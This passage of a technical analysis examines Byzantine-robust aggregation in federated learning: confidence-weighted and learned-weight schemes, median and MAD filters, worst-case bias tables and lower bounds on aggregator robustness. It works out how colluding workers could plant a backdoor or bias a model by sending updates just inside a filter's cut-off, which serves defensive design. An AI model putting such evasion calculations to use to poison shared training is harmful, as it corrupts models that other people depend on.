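None of these attacks was designed to evade the filter. The attackers trained on bad data, sometimes for extra passes, and sent the result either unchanged or scaled up. They did not estimate the line, the threshold or δ, or choose values that would keep their weight high. The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that the filter catches an ordinary backdoor, but we can infer little from it about colluders who know the rule.

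### The missing factor of α

Fu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, for a model with a single parameter and with the median in place of the line. They split the error into three parts: the largest error of any honest worker, the error of the median, and the colluders' contribution

Σ z|y − m| / Σ z

Here z is a worker's confidence, y is its value and m is the median. The numerator sums over the colluders and the denominator sums over all workers. Fu and colleagues replace this weighted average with the largest colluder residual that escapes correction, which is Z/δ in normalised units. With ten workers and δ = 0.01, this residual is 89.

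This step gives a valid but loose bound. The bound no longer depends on α, the colluders' share, so it is the same whether they make up 0.1% or 49% of the workers. It also gives full weight to the largest possible residual, although the filter assigns a value at that distance a confidence of only 0.01.

Keeping the weights in the calculation fixes both problems. Let s be the scale that normalises the residuals. A colluder within the threshold has a confidence of 1 and a residual of at most Zs, so the product of its confidence and residual is at most Zs. Beyond the threshold, its confidence is Zs divided by its residual, so the product is exactly Zs. If the correction applies, the product is zero. Each colluder therefore adds at most Zs to the upper sum, and all colluders together add at most αKZs.

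The lower sum can't be too small either, because at least half of the K workers have residuals no larger than the median absolute residual. If that median is within the threshold, as it is with ten workers, each of those workers has full confidence and the lower sum is at least K/2. The colluders' contribution is then at most

αKZs / (K/2) = 2αZs

If the median absolute residual is larger than Zs, the same argument gives a limit of 2α times that residual instead. With one colluder among ten, the new limit is 0.18s, about 500 times smaller than 89s, and it no longer depends on δ.

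But this repair works only if each value's weight depends on that value's own residual. In the full algorithm, each worker has one weight for its entire model, and a large residual in one parameter hardly changes that weight. Suppose the two colluders in the ten-worker example behave like typical honest workers on every parameter except one, where they send 10. Their confidence on that parameter is about 0.01, but a worker's weight comes from a sum over millions of parameters, so all ten workers end up with nearly equal weights. The server then outputs about 2.8 for the attacked parameter, the same as plain averaging, whereas a separate weight for that parameter would have given 1.02.

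The fifth step's standard deviations don't solve this. Even if attacked parameters count twice as much as the others, a colluder who alters 10% of the model keeps about 82% of an honest worker's weight. The damage to a parameter is still at most the colluders' share of the final weight times the largest uncorrected residual, but that residual is again Z/δ. The share can also exceed α, because colluders can get high confidence by sending ordinary values elsewhere, while honest workers with unusual data lose theirs. The guarantee therefore fails because of the single weight, which Fu and colleagues credit with stopping the backdoor.

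### Newer weighting schemes

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) weights each worker's update by the estimated probability that the worker is honest. The server starts with the unweighted average and variance of the updates. It uses them to estimate the probabilities, recomputes both with the probabilities as weights, and repeats until they converge. The weight has the form 1/(1 + A·exp(r²/2)), where r is the distance of the worker's update from the current average in units of the current spread. A grows with the estimated fraction of hostile workers, so nobody has to specify that fraction in advance.

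This pull curve also rises and then falls. If A is 0.01, the pull peaks at about r = 2.4, with a height of 2.0. The printed algorithm sets every probability to 1 at the start, which makes A zero and leaves all the weights at 1 forever, so an implementation has to start the probabilities slightly below 1. A also contains the spread in its original units, so multiplying every update by a constant changes the weights.

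With eight hostile workers among 20 on CIFAR-10, the method kept 88% accuracy when attackers reversed and enlarged their updates, compared with 64% to 65% for the median and 74% to 78% for the geometric median. A version of Krum that averages several updates did equally well, but Karakulev and colleagues had to set how many updates it kept. Their theoretical guarantee is for finding the tightest subset of K − M workers when M of the K are hostile, a harder problem that the algorithm only approximates. The squared bias of the exact solution is at most 4(1 + M/(K − 2M)) times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. Like Fu and colleagues' bound, this one does not shrink to zero as the colluders' share does. At M = 0 the factor is still 4, even though the exact solution is then the plain average, which has no bias.

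*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the weights along with the model. Parsa and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, existing methods typically remove suspected workers and weight the rest equally, which overlooks Fu and colleagues' scheme. Their server takes a trial step with the old weights and sends the resulting model to the workers, who return their losses and new gradients. A worker's weight rises if its gradient agrees with the others' and falls if it reports a high loss. The server then keeps the largest few weights, caps each one and makes them sum to 1. Each round takes two exchanges between the server and the workers. Colluders can falsify their losses as well as their gradients, reporting a low loss to keep their weights from falling.

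If b of n workers collude, capping each weight at 1/(n − b) limits the colluders' final share to b/(n − b), or 25% when a fifth of the workers collude. But to set this cap, the server again needs an estimate of b.

The error bound in this paper assumes that no hostile update is longer than the longest honest one. The server can approximate this condition by shortening long updates. The bound's main terms grow with the number of colluders rather than their share, so at a fixed share, having ten times as many workers makes the bound about three times larger, all else equal. This growth probably comes more from the proof technique than from the method.

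In tests with 200 workers, 40% of them hostile, the learned weights gave 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. Parsa and colleagues report only that their method matched the strongest alternatives against "A Little Is Enough", an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, change the direction of each update instead of just its weight. The server trains briefly on a small trusted dataset (3,000 examples by default) to obtain a reference update. It rescales every worker's update to the reference's length and mixes in some of the reference:

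new update = (1 − λ) × rescaled update + λ × reference

Here λ = c(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the update and the reference, and c is a setting between 0 and 1. An update that points the same way as the reference changes only in length. With c = 0.5, an update that points the opposite way becomes the reference.

Colluders again do best at an intermediate angle. With c = 0.5, the part of the modified update perpendicular to the reference is largest when the original update is 60 degrees from the reference, and it is then 65% of the reference's length. With c = 1, the correction can overshoot, turning an exactly reversed update into three times the reference.

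Xiao and colleagues' method does not need an honest majority, because its centre comes from trusted data. But the server needs data that resemble the workers', which may be hard to get in the settings where federated learning is attractive. They prove convergence for values of c that depend on the fraction of hostile workers in the round and on how well the hostile updates align with the reference. The server cannot observe either of these directly.

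## How much bias fits under the cut-off

In the ten-worker example, eight honest updates average 1.0, and a cut-off of 3 removes two colluders who send 10. If each colluder instead sends 1.469, the median is still 1.025 and the scaled MAD is still 0.148, so the filter accepts values up to 1.025 + 3 × 0.148, just under 1.47. All ten updates pass and average 1.094, a bias of 0.094, or about 0.8 honest standard deviations.

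If the colluders send 1.48, the filter discards both of their updates and the bias is zero. They therefore need a good estimate of the edge, but they can leave a margin, because stopping 10% short of the edge reduces the bias by only about 10%. Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.

### The formula for the bias

Let μ be the average of the honest updates, c the centre the filter uses and s its scale. Suppose the colluders hold a share α of the weight, all send the same value x, and every update passes. The output is then (1 − α)μ + αx, which differs from μ by α(x − μ). The cut-off allows x to be as large as c + ks. Substituting that value gives

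bias = α × (k × s + shift of the centre)

where the shift of the centre is c − μ. In the example this is 0.2 × (0.445 + 0.025) = 0.094.

Colluders at the edge of the window of accepted values pull the average directly, and they also change the filter. They raise the median, which shifts the window up, and they increase the typical distance from the median (the MAD), which widens it. A filter that used only the honest updates' median and MAD, 1.0 and 0.111, would accept values up to 1.33 and have a bias of 0.067. The higher median adds 0.005 to that bias, and the larger MAD adds 0.022.

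The colluders gain nothing by sending one extreme update to widen the filter's window. Once an update's distance from the median exceeds the median absolute deviation (MAD), moving it farther out changes neither the median nor the MAD. The filter discards an update at one million, which widens the window no more than an update at 1.469 would.

### When honest updates are lost

The formula needs a correction if the filter also discards honest updates. Let h be the share of the total weight that belongs to those lost updates, and v their average. Then

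bias = [α(x − μ) + h(μ − v)] / (1 − h)

Colluders who push upwards raise the window, so the filter removes more honest updates at the low end than at the high end. This makes v smaller than μ, so the second term adds to the bias. Dividing by 1 − h then increases the total, because the colluders hold a larger share of the remaining updates.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this correction matters a great deal. When each update is a single number, the aggregator in its proof averages the n − f updates with the smallest variance, where n is the number of workers and f is the assumed number of colluders. With nine workers, three of them colluders, let three honest workers send −1 and three send 1, so the honest average is 0 and the honest spread is 1. If the colluders send 2, the six updates with the smallest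 variance are the three 1s and the three 2s. The aggregator drops the honest workers at −1 and outputs 1.5. In the formula, the colluders contribute 1/3 × 2 and the dropped workers 1/3 × 1. These add up to 1, and dividing by 2/3 gives 1.5.

A filter based on the median and MAD would keep the honest workers at −1, but it allows more bias on the same data. With three colluders far above the rest, the median is 1 and the median distance from it is 2. The scaled MAD is therefore 2.97, and at k = 3 the colluders can send almost 9.9. The resulting bias is 3.3, more than twice as large as before. About nine tenths of it comes from the width of the window and the rest from the shifted median.

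### The bias with many honest workers

To see how the bias depends on α, suppose many honest workers send updates that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so all results are in units of σ. Let Φ(z) be the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z.

Half of the total weight lies below the median, m. If the colluders are all above it, that half is entirely honest, so (1 − α)Φ(m) = 1/2, and

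m = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − α)))

The median distance, D, is the distance from m within which half of the total weight lies. The colluders are farther out than that, so D satisfies

(1 − α) × [Φ(m + D) − Φ(m − D)] = 1/2

This equation has no simple solution, but it is quick to solve numerically. The scale is 1.4826 × D. For α = 0.2, m is Φ⁻¹(0.625) = 0.319, D is 0.933 and the scale is 1.383. At k = 3, the edge is 0.319 + 3 × 1.383 = 4.47, and a fifth of that is 0.89.

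| Colluders' share, α | Bias of the plain median | Scaled MAD | Edge at k = 3 | Bias of the filter | Bias if centre and scale were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 3.57 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.38 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.84 | 6.08 | 1.82 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 2.88 | 9.61 | 3.84 | 1.2 |

The filter rejects fewer than one honest update in a thousand in these cases, so the correction hardly matters. Doubling α from 0.2 to 0.4 more than quadruples the bias, because the colluders supply a larger share of the updates and the filter's acceptance window widens. The bias is 10σ at α = 0.49.

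In the simulations in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, the median's bias approached 0.97 with 60% honest data, which matches the entry for the median. An estimator with Tukey's biweight gave the outliers no weight when its scale was right, but began to give them weight once the scale was too large by a factor of 1.2 with 100 values, or 1.3 with 1,000. Colluders with a 40% share inflate the MAD by a factor of 2.9, which is above both thresholds.

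If α stays the same, adding workers reduces the noise but none of these biases, so the result can be more misleading. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated normal data with a fraction of the values set to 4σ. They applied Huber's estimator and calculated the usual 95% confidence intervals, which don't allow for bias. With 10% of the values contaminated, the intervals contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20, but only 39% for samples of 200. With 20% contaminated, the figures were 82% and 0%.

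### Most of the excess comes from the scale

The last two columns of the table differ because the filter has to estimate its centre and scale from data that include the colluders. More than three quarters of that difference comes from the inflated scale. At α = 0.3, for example, the filter's bias exceeds the ideal by 0.92σ. The shifted median accounts for 0.17σ of this excess and the inflated MAD for 0.75σ.

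A designer might therefore look for a scale that colluders can inflate less, though there is little to gain within one class of estimators. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Bias Robust Estimation of Scale*, show that a scaled MAD about the median comes close to the smallest possible worst-case bias among rules that estimate centre and scale jointly by a method of Huber's. When they allowed more freedom in the choice of centre, the near-optimal scale was the shorth, the length of the shortest interval containing half of the data.

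The shorth has an advantage here because the shortest half doesn't have to be centred on the median, which the colluders have moved. Half its length, scaled to match σ on clean normal data, is 1.32 at α = 0.2 and 2.05 at α = 0.4, compared with 1.38 and 2.88 for the MAD. If the filter keeps the median as its centre but uses this scale, the bias at k = 3 falls from 0.89 to 0.85 at α = 0.2, and from 3.84 to 2.85 at α = 0.4. The change is therefore worthwhile mainly when there may be many colluders.

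Fixing the scale in advance would remove the inflation. With the median as centre and the true σ as scale, the bias at α = 0.3 is 1.07 rather than 1.82. But σ changes during training, and someone has to measure it on honest updates. Lee and colleagues describe this as a practical obstacle for existing filters whose thresholds depend on the honest variance. The person training the model may have no clean data, and computing the variance at every step would require a separate training run on clean data first.

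### Why the plain median does better

In every row of the table, the filter's bias is at least two and a half times that of the median it starts from. In the ten-worker example, outputting the median gives a bias of 0.025, about a quarter of the filter's 0.094.

The median depends on how many updates lie on each side of it, whereas an average depends on how far away they are. When α is small, a colluder anywhere above the median moves it by about as much as an accepted update 1.25σ from the centre would move an average. With k = 3, a colluder's update can be 3σ or more from the centre and still pass the filter. Discarding distant updates and averaging the rest therefore brings back some of the weakness that the median had removed.

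Statisticians compare estimators by their maximum-bias curves, which give the largest bias that a share α of bad data can cause in a very large sample. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, trace the idea to Peter Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted in 1992) and say that researchers usually neglect the curve because it is hard to derive. Huber studied estimators between the mean and the median for contaminated normal data. He also found that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all estimators that shift by the same amount as the data. *Lower Bounds for Contamination Bias* (He and Simpson, 1993) later gave a lower bound for a wide range of statistical models that includes this result as a special case.

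For rules whose pull grows with distance and then levels off, the curve follows from a balance of forces. At a displacement t, the honest updates pull the estimate back with an average force that depends on t, while the colluders pull outwards with the maximum force. Fraiman and colleagues write this as

average honest pull at t = maximum pull × α / (1 − α)

For the median, every update pulls with a force of 1 in its own direction, so the average honest pull is 2Φ(t) − 1. Setting this equal to α/(1 − α) gives Φ(t) = 1/(2(1 − α)), as before. For Huber's rule with its usual constant and a known scale, the equation gives a bias of 0.42 at α = 0.2, compared with 0.32 for the median and 0.6 for a hard cut-off at 3 with known centre and scale. The equation doesn't apply to the hard cut-off, where updates beyond the edge have no pull.

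Near α = 0, the curve is almost a straight line for the estimators discussed here. Adrover and Ruiz give the standard approximation, which multiplies the share of bad data by the curve's initial slope. The slope is 1.25 for the median, 2.38 for the filter at k = 2 and 3.04 at k = 3. The approximation is too low at larger shares. At α = 0.3 and k = 3, it predicts a bias of 0.91σ, half of the true 1.82σ, because it leaves out most of the inflation of the scale. It must fail near the breakdown point, where, as Adrover and Ruiz point out, the maximum bias goes to infinity.

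### What the filter buys

The filter's advantage over the median is its precision when nobody attacks. With 100 honest workers, the noise from round to round is about 0.102σ for the filter at k = 3 and about 0.125σ for the median. Martin and Zamar (1993) note in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location* that the median minimises the worst-case bias but may be too imprecise on normal data for some uses. They therefore look for the most precise estimator whose maximum bias stays below a chosen limit.

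Whether the gain justifies the risk depends on how often attacks happen. The average squared error adds the squared bias to the squared noise, so a filter that is slightly better in peaceful rounds can afford to be much worse in a few others. With 100 workers and colluders who hold a tenth of the weight, the filter at k = 3 has the lower average only if they attack in fewer than about one round in 20. If they hold a fifth of the weight, the limit is about one round in 130. With 20 workers, noise matters more, and the limits are about one round in four and one in 26. (These estimates ignore the change in noise during an attack.)

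Fraiman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they minimised a 95% bound on total error, including bias and noise. Their best estimators were nearly identical to Huber's rule with an adjusted constant, c, and the rule approaches the median as c approaches zero. For 20 values with 5% contamination, the best c was 1.158. For 500 values with 20% contamination, it was 0.176, so the best estimator was close to the median. At 20% contamination, increasing the sample from 20 values to 500 only roughly halved the bound, from 0.90σ to 0.44σ, while the noise in a plain average would have fallen to a fifth.

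All these comparisons assume that honest updates are spread symmetrically. If they aren't, the median can be biased even without colluders. For exponentially distributed updates, the median lies 0.31σ below the mean, while the average of the updates left after a cut-off at 3 lies 0.18σ below it. *A note on bias robustness of the median* (Chen, 1998) proves that the median has the smallest possible maximum bias when the honest distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but loses this property under several definitions of bias when the distribution is asymmetric. A designer who sees skewed updates in the logs therefore has a good reason to prefer a filter, however often attacks occur.

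### Choosing k

The same calculation gives the worst-case bias for other cut-offs. The biases in this table are in units of σ and include the correction for lost honest updates.

| α | Median | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 2.5 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.82 |
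| 0.4 | 0.97 | 2.12 | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.84 |

At α = 0.2, lowering k from 3 to 2 reduces the bias by almost a third, but the filter's efficiency without an attack falls from 97% to 77%. Below k = 1.5, the designer loses a lot of precision for almost no further reduction in bias. At k = 1, the filter discards 32% of honest updates in rounds without an attack, and the bias at α = 0.2 is still 0.53. The tighter cut-off leaves the colluders less room, but it also makes the filter remove many more honest updates from the low end than from the high end, which pushes the average in the direction the colluders want.

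Raising the cut-off k increases the bias without changing the breakdown point. With a cut-off of either 3 or 10, the bias stays finite until the colluders reach half of the weight, but at α = 0.2 it is 0.89σ with a cut-off of 3 and 2.8σ with a cut-off of 10. Gervini and Yohai (2002) warn in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* that the same happens in robust regression, the fitting of lines and surfaces to data with outliers, where a very large cut-off would keep the breakdown point but increase the maximum bias.

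To choose k from a tolerated bias:

1. Decide on the largest weight share, α, that the system should withstand.
2. Express the largest acceptable bias, b, in units of σ.
3. Calculate the shifted median, m, and the inflated scale, s, for that α. For α = 0.2 they are 0.319 and 1.383.
4. Solve b = α(ks + m) for the cut-off, which gives k = (b/α − m)/s.
5. Put this k into the formula that allows for lost honest updates. If the bias is above b, lower k slightly and repeat.

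For α = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the fourth step gives k = 2.3. The full formula gives a bias of 0.71 at that cut-off, so the designer lowers k to 2.25, where the bias is 0.69 and the filter discards 2.4% of honest updates when nobody attacks. For α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the fourth step gives k = 4.2, but a cut-off that high has little benefit because a cut-off of 3 keeps nearly all of the precision and has a lower worst-case bias.

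Some bias targets can't be met by lowering the cut-off. For α = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the fourth step gives k = 1.58, but the bias there is 0.56, and no useful lower value of k brings it below about 0.53. The designer would instead have to output the median or limit the colluders' weight in some other way.

A sensible starting point for b is the noise in the honest average, because a smaller bias would be hard to notice and would matter little in a single round. With 100 honest workers, this noise is 0.1σ. At k = 3, colluders can cause that much bias with about 3% of the weight.

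With only 20 honest workers, the MAD is typically off by 26%, so the bias in a particular round can be higher than in the table even if the average is about right. If the limit applies to each round rather than to the average, dividing k by 1.26 leaves some margin, though the bias can still exceed the limit in some rounds.

### Adaptive cut-offs

A fixed cut-off discards honest updates even when nothing about them is suspicious. Gervini and Yohai avoid this by discarding data only when there are more large residuals than a normal distribution predicts. For every threshold t from 2.5 upwards, their method takes the fraction of residuals beyond t and subtracts the predicted fraction. The largest excess is the estimated fraction of outliers, and the method discards that fraction of the data, starting with the largest residuals.

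With 1,000 workers, about 12 normal residuals should lie beyond 2.5 and about three beyond 3. If the residuals match this pattern, the method discards almost nothing, whereas a fixed cut-off at 2.5 would discard all 12. If 60 residuals lie beyond 3, which is 57 more than expected, the method discards the 57 most extreme updates. On normal data without outliers, the method's loss of precision disappears as the sample grows.

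Colluders who know this rule can send values with a normalised residual just below 2.5. The method doesn't check for an excess there, so it keeps them all. They can also place a few values farther out to imitate a normal tail, but at α = 0.2 this adds less than 0.01σ to the bias. Against informed colluders, the adaptive rule is therefore about as good as a fixed cut-off at 2.5, with a bias of 0.76σ at α = 0.2. It is still better if honest updates are close to normal, because its worst case is nearly the same and it does almost no harm in rounds without an attack. If honest updates have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the method finds an excess even without colluders and starts to discard honest workers.

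Gervini and Yohai report that their weighting step barely increases the maximum bias. With 20% contamination, it rose from 1.52 for the initial estimator to 1.56 after weighting, and a fixed cut-off at 2.5 gave the same figures to two decimal places. In the calculation above, filtering more than doubles the bias of the median. The increase is smaller in their test because they started from least median of squares, a regression method whose own bias is already large. In regression, outliers can have extreme values of the explanatory variables as well. When each update is a single number, the filter starts from the median, which has the smallest maximum bias available on normal data, so averaging can increase the bias much more.

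## How the bound depends on the colluders' share of weight

On normal data, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any rule, but colluders with 20% of the weight can still shift it by 0.32σ. No other rule can remove this bias, because some of it depends only on the colluders' share and on how much the honest updates vary. Calculations below without a named source are original.

### Two worlds with the same updates

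Suppose the server could receive the same set of updates in two scenarios that have different colluders and therefore different honest averages. The server's rule depends only on the updates, so its output is the same in both scenarios. If the honest averages are a distance g apart, that output is at least g/2 away from one of them.

For normal updates, the size of the unavoidable bias depends on how far apart the two averages can be. Let σ be 1 and call the distance 2t. The honest updates form a bell curve with an area of 1 − α, centred at 0 in world A and at 2t in world B. The data have to leave room for either curve, so at each point they must reach at least the higher of the two. The area under that outline is 2(1 − α)Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below t. The area can't exceed the total weight of 1, so the largest possible t satisfies

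Φ(t) = 1 / (2(1 − α))

The median's worst-case bias satisfies the same equation, which is why no rule can beat the median on normal data. When α is small, t is about 1.25α, so halving the colluders' share halves the unavoidable bias.

At α = 0.2, the two honest averages are 0.64σ apart, and the data are symmetric about the point halfway between them. In world A, the colluders supply the values missing on the upper side, which lie on average 1.6σ above the honest mean. These values are ordinary, so no reasonable cut-off would remove them. The colluders can also draw them at random without seeing any honest updates.

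### When only the variance is bounded

A normal distribution has very few values far from its centre, which limits what colluders can pass off as honest. If the designer knows only that the honest updates have a standard deviation of σ, a small fraction of them could be very far away. Moving a share α of the updates to a distance of σ/√α gives a variance of about σ² however small α is. It also moves the average by

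α × σ/√α = √α × σ

This bias arises from discarding the distant updates if they are honest, or from keeping them if they come from colluders.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a version of this result with random updates. They write δ for the fraction of workers who collude and ρ² for a limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, which is 2σ² when each update is a single number. The proof compares two cases. In the first, each update is ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. In the second, every honest update is 0 and the colluders imitate the rare large values. This takes only half of the colluders on average, so at least half of the time there are enough of them to make the two cases look identical. The printed theorem gives δρ² as a lower bound on the expected squared error. However, the averages in the two cases differ by only √δ × ρ/2, so the proof establishes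 that the error grows with √δ but does not establish the constant in the theorem.

When there are few colluders, √α is much larger than α. At α = 0.01, the unavoidable bias is 0.013σ for normal updates, while in the construction with distant updates the two possible averages differ by 0.1σ. Karimireddy and colleagues expect nearly normal noise in standard image recognition with large batches, and heavier tails in language tasks and on imbalanced data.

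If every honest update lies within a distance R of a known point, the bound is again proportional to α. The server can move any update farther away than R back to distance R, which leaves the honest updates unchanged. The colluders can then shift the average by at most 2αR.

### Two ways to state a guarantee

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every colluder fraction δ up to δ_max, the expected squared bias is at most

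c × δ × ρ²

Here δ_max is the breakdown point the rule is guaranteed to reach, and c measures how good its output is below that point. The bias is allowed to grow with √δ, which is unavoidable when only the variance is bounded, but it must be zero when nobody colludes.

The constant c can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule that repeatedly shortens distant updates meets the definition with δ_max = 0.1 and c = 4000. When a tenth of the workers collude, the guarantee allows a bias of up to 20ρ, or about 28σ if each update is a single number. They did not try to optimise the constant, and the rule does far better than this bound in their experiments.

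The second definition involves no probabilities. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group of n − f of them,

squared distance from the output to the group's average ≤ κ × the group's average squared distance from its own average

The condition covers every group of that size because the server has no way to identify the honest one. When the updates are single numbers, the bias is at most √κ × σ.

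Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose eight of ten workers send 0 and two send 1, with f = 2. If the eight who sent 0 are honest, they all agree, so the output must be 0 by definition. But the honest workers might instead be six of those who sent 0 and both who sent 1. The rule receives the same values in this case, so it still outputs 0. The honest workers' average is now 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the output has a bias of 0.58σ. Squaring this shows that κ must be at least 0.33, which is 2/(10 − 4).

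For unequal weights, the same argument gives α/(1 − 2α). The table compares this with the result for normal updates.

| Colluders' share | Unavoidable bias, normal updates | Smallest possible κ | Bias at that κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.010 | 0.10σ |
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.056 | 0.24σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.125 | 0.35σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.33 | 0.58σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.75 | 0.87σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 2.0 | 1.41σ |

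Both kinds of bias grow without limit as the colluders' share of weight approaches one half. If five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send a million, either group could be honest, and any output is at least 500,000 from one of the two possible honest averages. The honest updates don't vary in this example, so more precise workers wouldn't help. The server needs outside information, such as the trusted dataset in Xiao and colleagues' method.

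### How close known rules come

The median, which is optimal for normal data, does badly under the second definition. Suppose there is one colluder among nine workers, and four of the honest workers send −1 while the other four send 1. The honest workers' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If the colluder sends 1, the median becomes 1, a bias of a full σ. Adding more honest workers, split evenly in the same way, doesn't reduce this bias. Allouah and colleagues use this example to show that κ doesn't shrink towards zero as the colluders' share does for the median, the geometric median or Krum.

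A filter based on the median and MAD has a similar weakness when the MAD is zero. If slightly more than half of the honest workers send 0 and the rest send 1, the filter discards every 1, and the bias is close to σ even though nobody colludes.

A rule that satisfies the original condition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines κ* as the smallest value that works. A published κ is only an upper limit on κ*, and a rule with a lower published value may just have a tighter proof. The next table gives the known limits on κ* when there are many workers and a fifth of them collude. MultiKrum here averages the n − f updates with the lowest Krum scores.

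| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most | Worst-case bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.58σ to 1.63σ |
| MultiKrum | 1.33 | 4.43 | 1.15σ to 2.11σ |
| Median, geometric median | 1.67 | 7.11 | 1.29σ to 2.67σ |
| Krum | 1.67 | 7.77 | 1.29σ to 2.79σ |

Bareilles and colleagues proved upper and lower limits for MultiKrum, which had no previous proof of robustness, and improved both limits for Krum. Their main theorem gives an upper limit, although the inequality is printed in reverse. Their example for Krum also gives the lower limit for the median. The upper limits for the trimmed mean and the two medians come from Allouah and colleagues.

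The lower and upper limits on MultiKrum's κ* are far apart when the colluders' share is small. At a share of 1%, κ* could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.33, so the theory doesn't yet establish whether MultiKrum's bias becomes small in that case. The trimmed mean's κ* shrinks in proportion to the colluders' share, as the smallest possible κ does.

### What heterogeneity adds

The spread of honest workers' updates, σ, comes from sampling noise and heterogeneity. Sampling noise arises because each worker uses a small sample of data, and larger batches reduce it. Heterogeneity is the lasting difference between workers whose data differ, and it remains however large the batches are. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and heterogeneity adds a variance of 4, so σ is 2.24. Batches 100 times larger would lower σ only to 2.00, and any bias limit proportional to σ would fall by about 10%.

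Allouah and colleagues show that after T rounds with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the average honest gradient at the chosen model has a squared length of at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. Here G² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' exact gradients and their mean. The average honest gradient would be zero at an optimum, so 4κG² bounds the error that may remain however long training runs.

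Some of this error is unavoidable. Suppose a parameter value of 0 best fits the data of eight workers, and a value of 1 best fits the data of two others. If the eight are honest and the two collude, the best value is 0. If instead two of the eight collude and the rest are honest, the best value is 0.25. The colluders can follow the training procedure on invented data, so no number of rounds will expose them. Allouah and colleagues prove that the remaining squared gradient is at least ¼ × f/(n − 2f) × G², which is 0.083G² when a fifth of the workers collude. Their guarantee for the trimmed mean is 10.7G², about 128 times higher. When the colluders' share is small, the error grows with it in the same way in both results, but the gap between them leaves the size of the error very uncertain.

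Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow the differences between workers to grow with the gradient itself. They replace G² with G² + B² × the squared length of the average gradient, because a fixed limit fails even for simple least-squares regression. The error that remains is then of order

κG² / (1 − κB²)

and Ruan and colleagues prove a matching lower limit, up to constants. With the smallest κ possible for a fifth of workers colluding, B = 1 increases the remaining error by half, and the formula breaks down at B = 1.73. With the trimmed mean's proven κ of 2.67, it breaks down at B = 0.61. Without momentum, sampling noise adds a similar term. Ruan and colleagues show that this term disappears if each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, but the part due to heterogeneity stays.

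Boudou and colleagues study how much a trained model changes when one honest training example changes. This sensitivity limits how much worse the model can perform on new data than on its training data. For convex problems and a particular robust rule, colluders who can only alter their training data increase the sensitivity in proportion to f/(n − f). If they can send anything, the increase is larger, of order √(f/(n − 2f)), at least when they make up a third or more of the workers. With 40% colluding, the two expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower limit on the increase for smaller groups of colluders who can send anything.

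### Mixing and bucketing

Averaging updates before applying the robust rule can reduce heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including the update itself. The server then applies a rule such as the median to these averages.

In the nine-worker example, with four honest workers at −1, four at 1 and a colluder at 1, each average covers eight updates. The updates at −1 become 0 and those at 1 become 0.25, so the median falls from 1 to 0.25. A colluder who knows about the mixing can cause more bias by sending just under 3, the largest value that is still among the eight nearest to the workers at 1. The median is then 0.5, half the bias without mixing.

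Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

When 1% of workers collude, mixing lowers the median's proven κ from 4.1 to 0.41. The formula's first factor is below 1 only if fewer than a ninth of the workers collude, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement for larger shares. For the median, the guaranteed improvement ends at about 9%. When a fifth of the workers collude, the formula gives 16.2, which is worse than the 7.1 already proven without mixing.

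Mixing can still work well beyond that range. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers that held very different data, and four of them (24%) colluded. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Accuracy without an attack was 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
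| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

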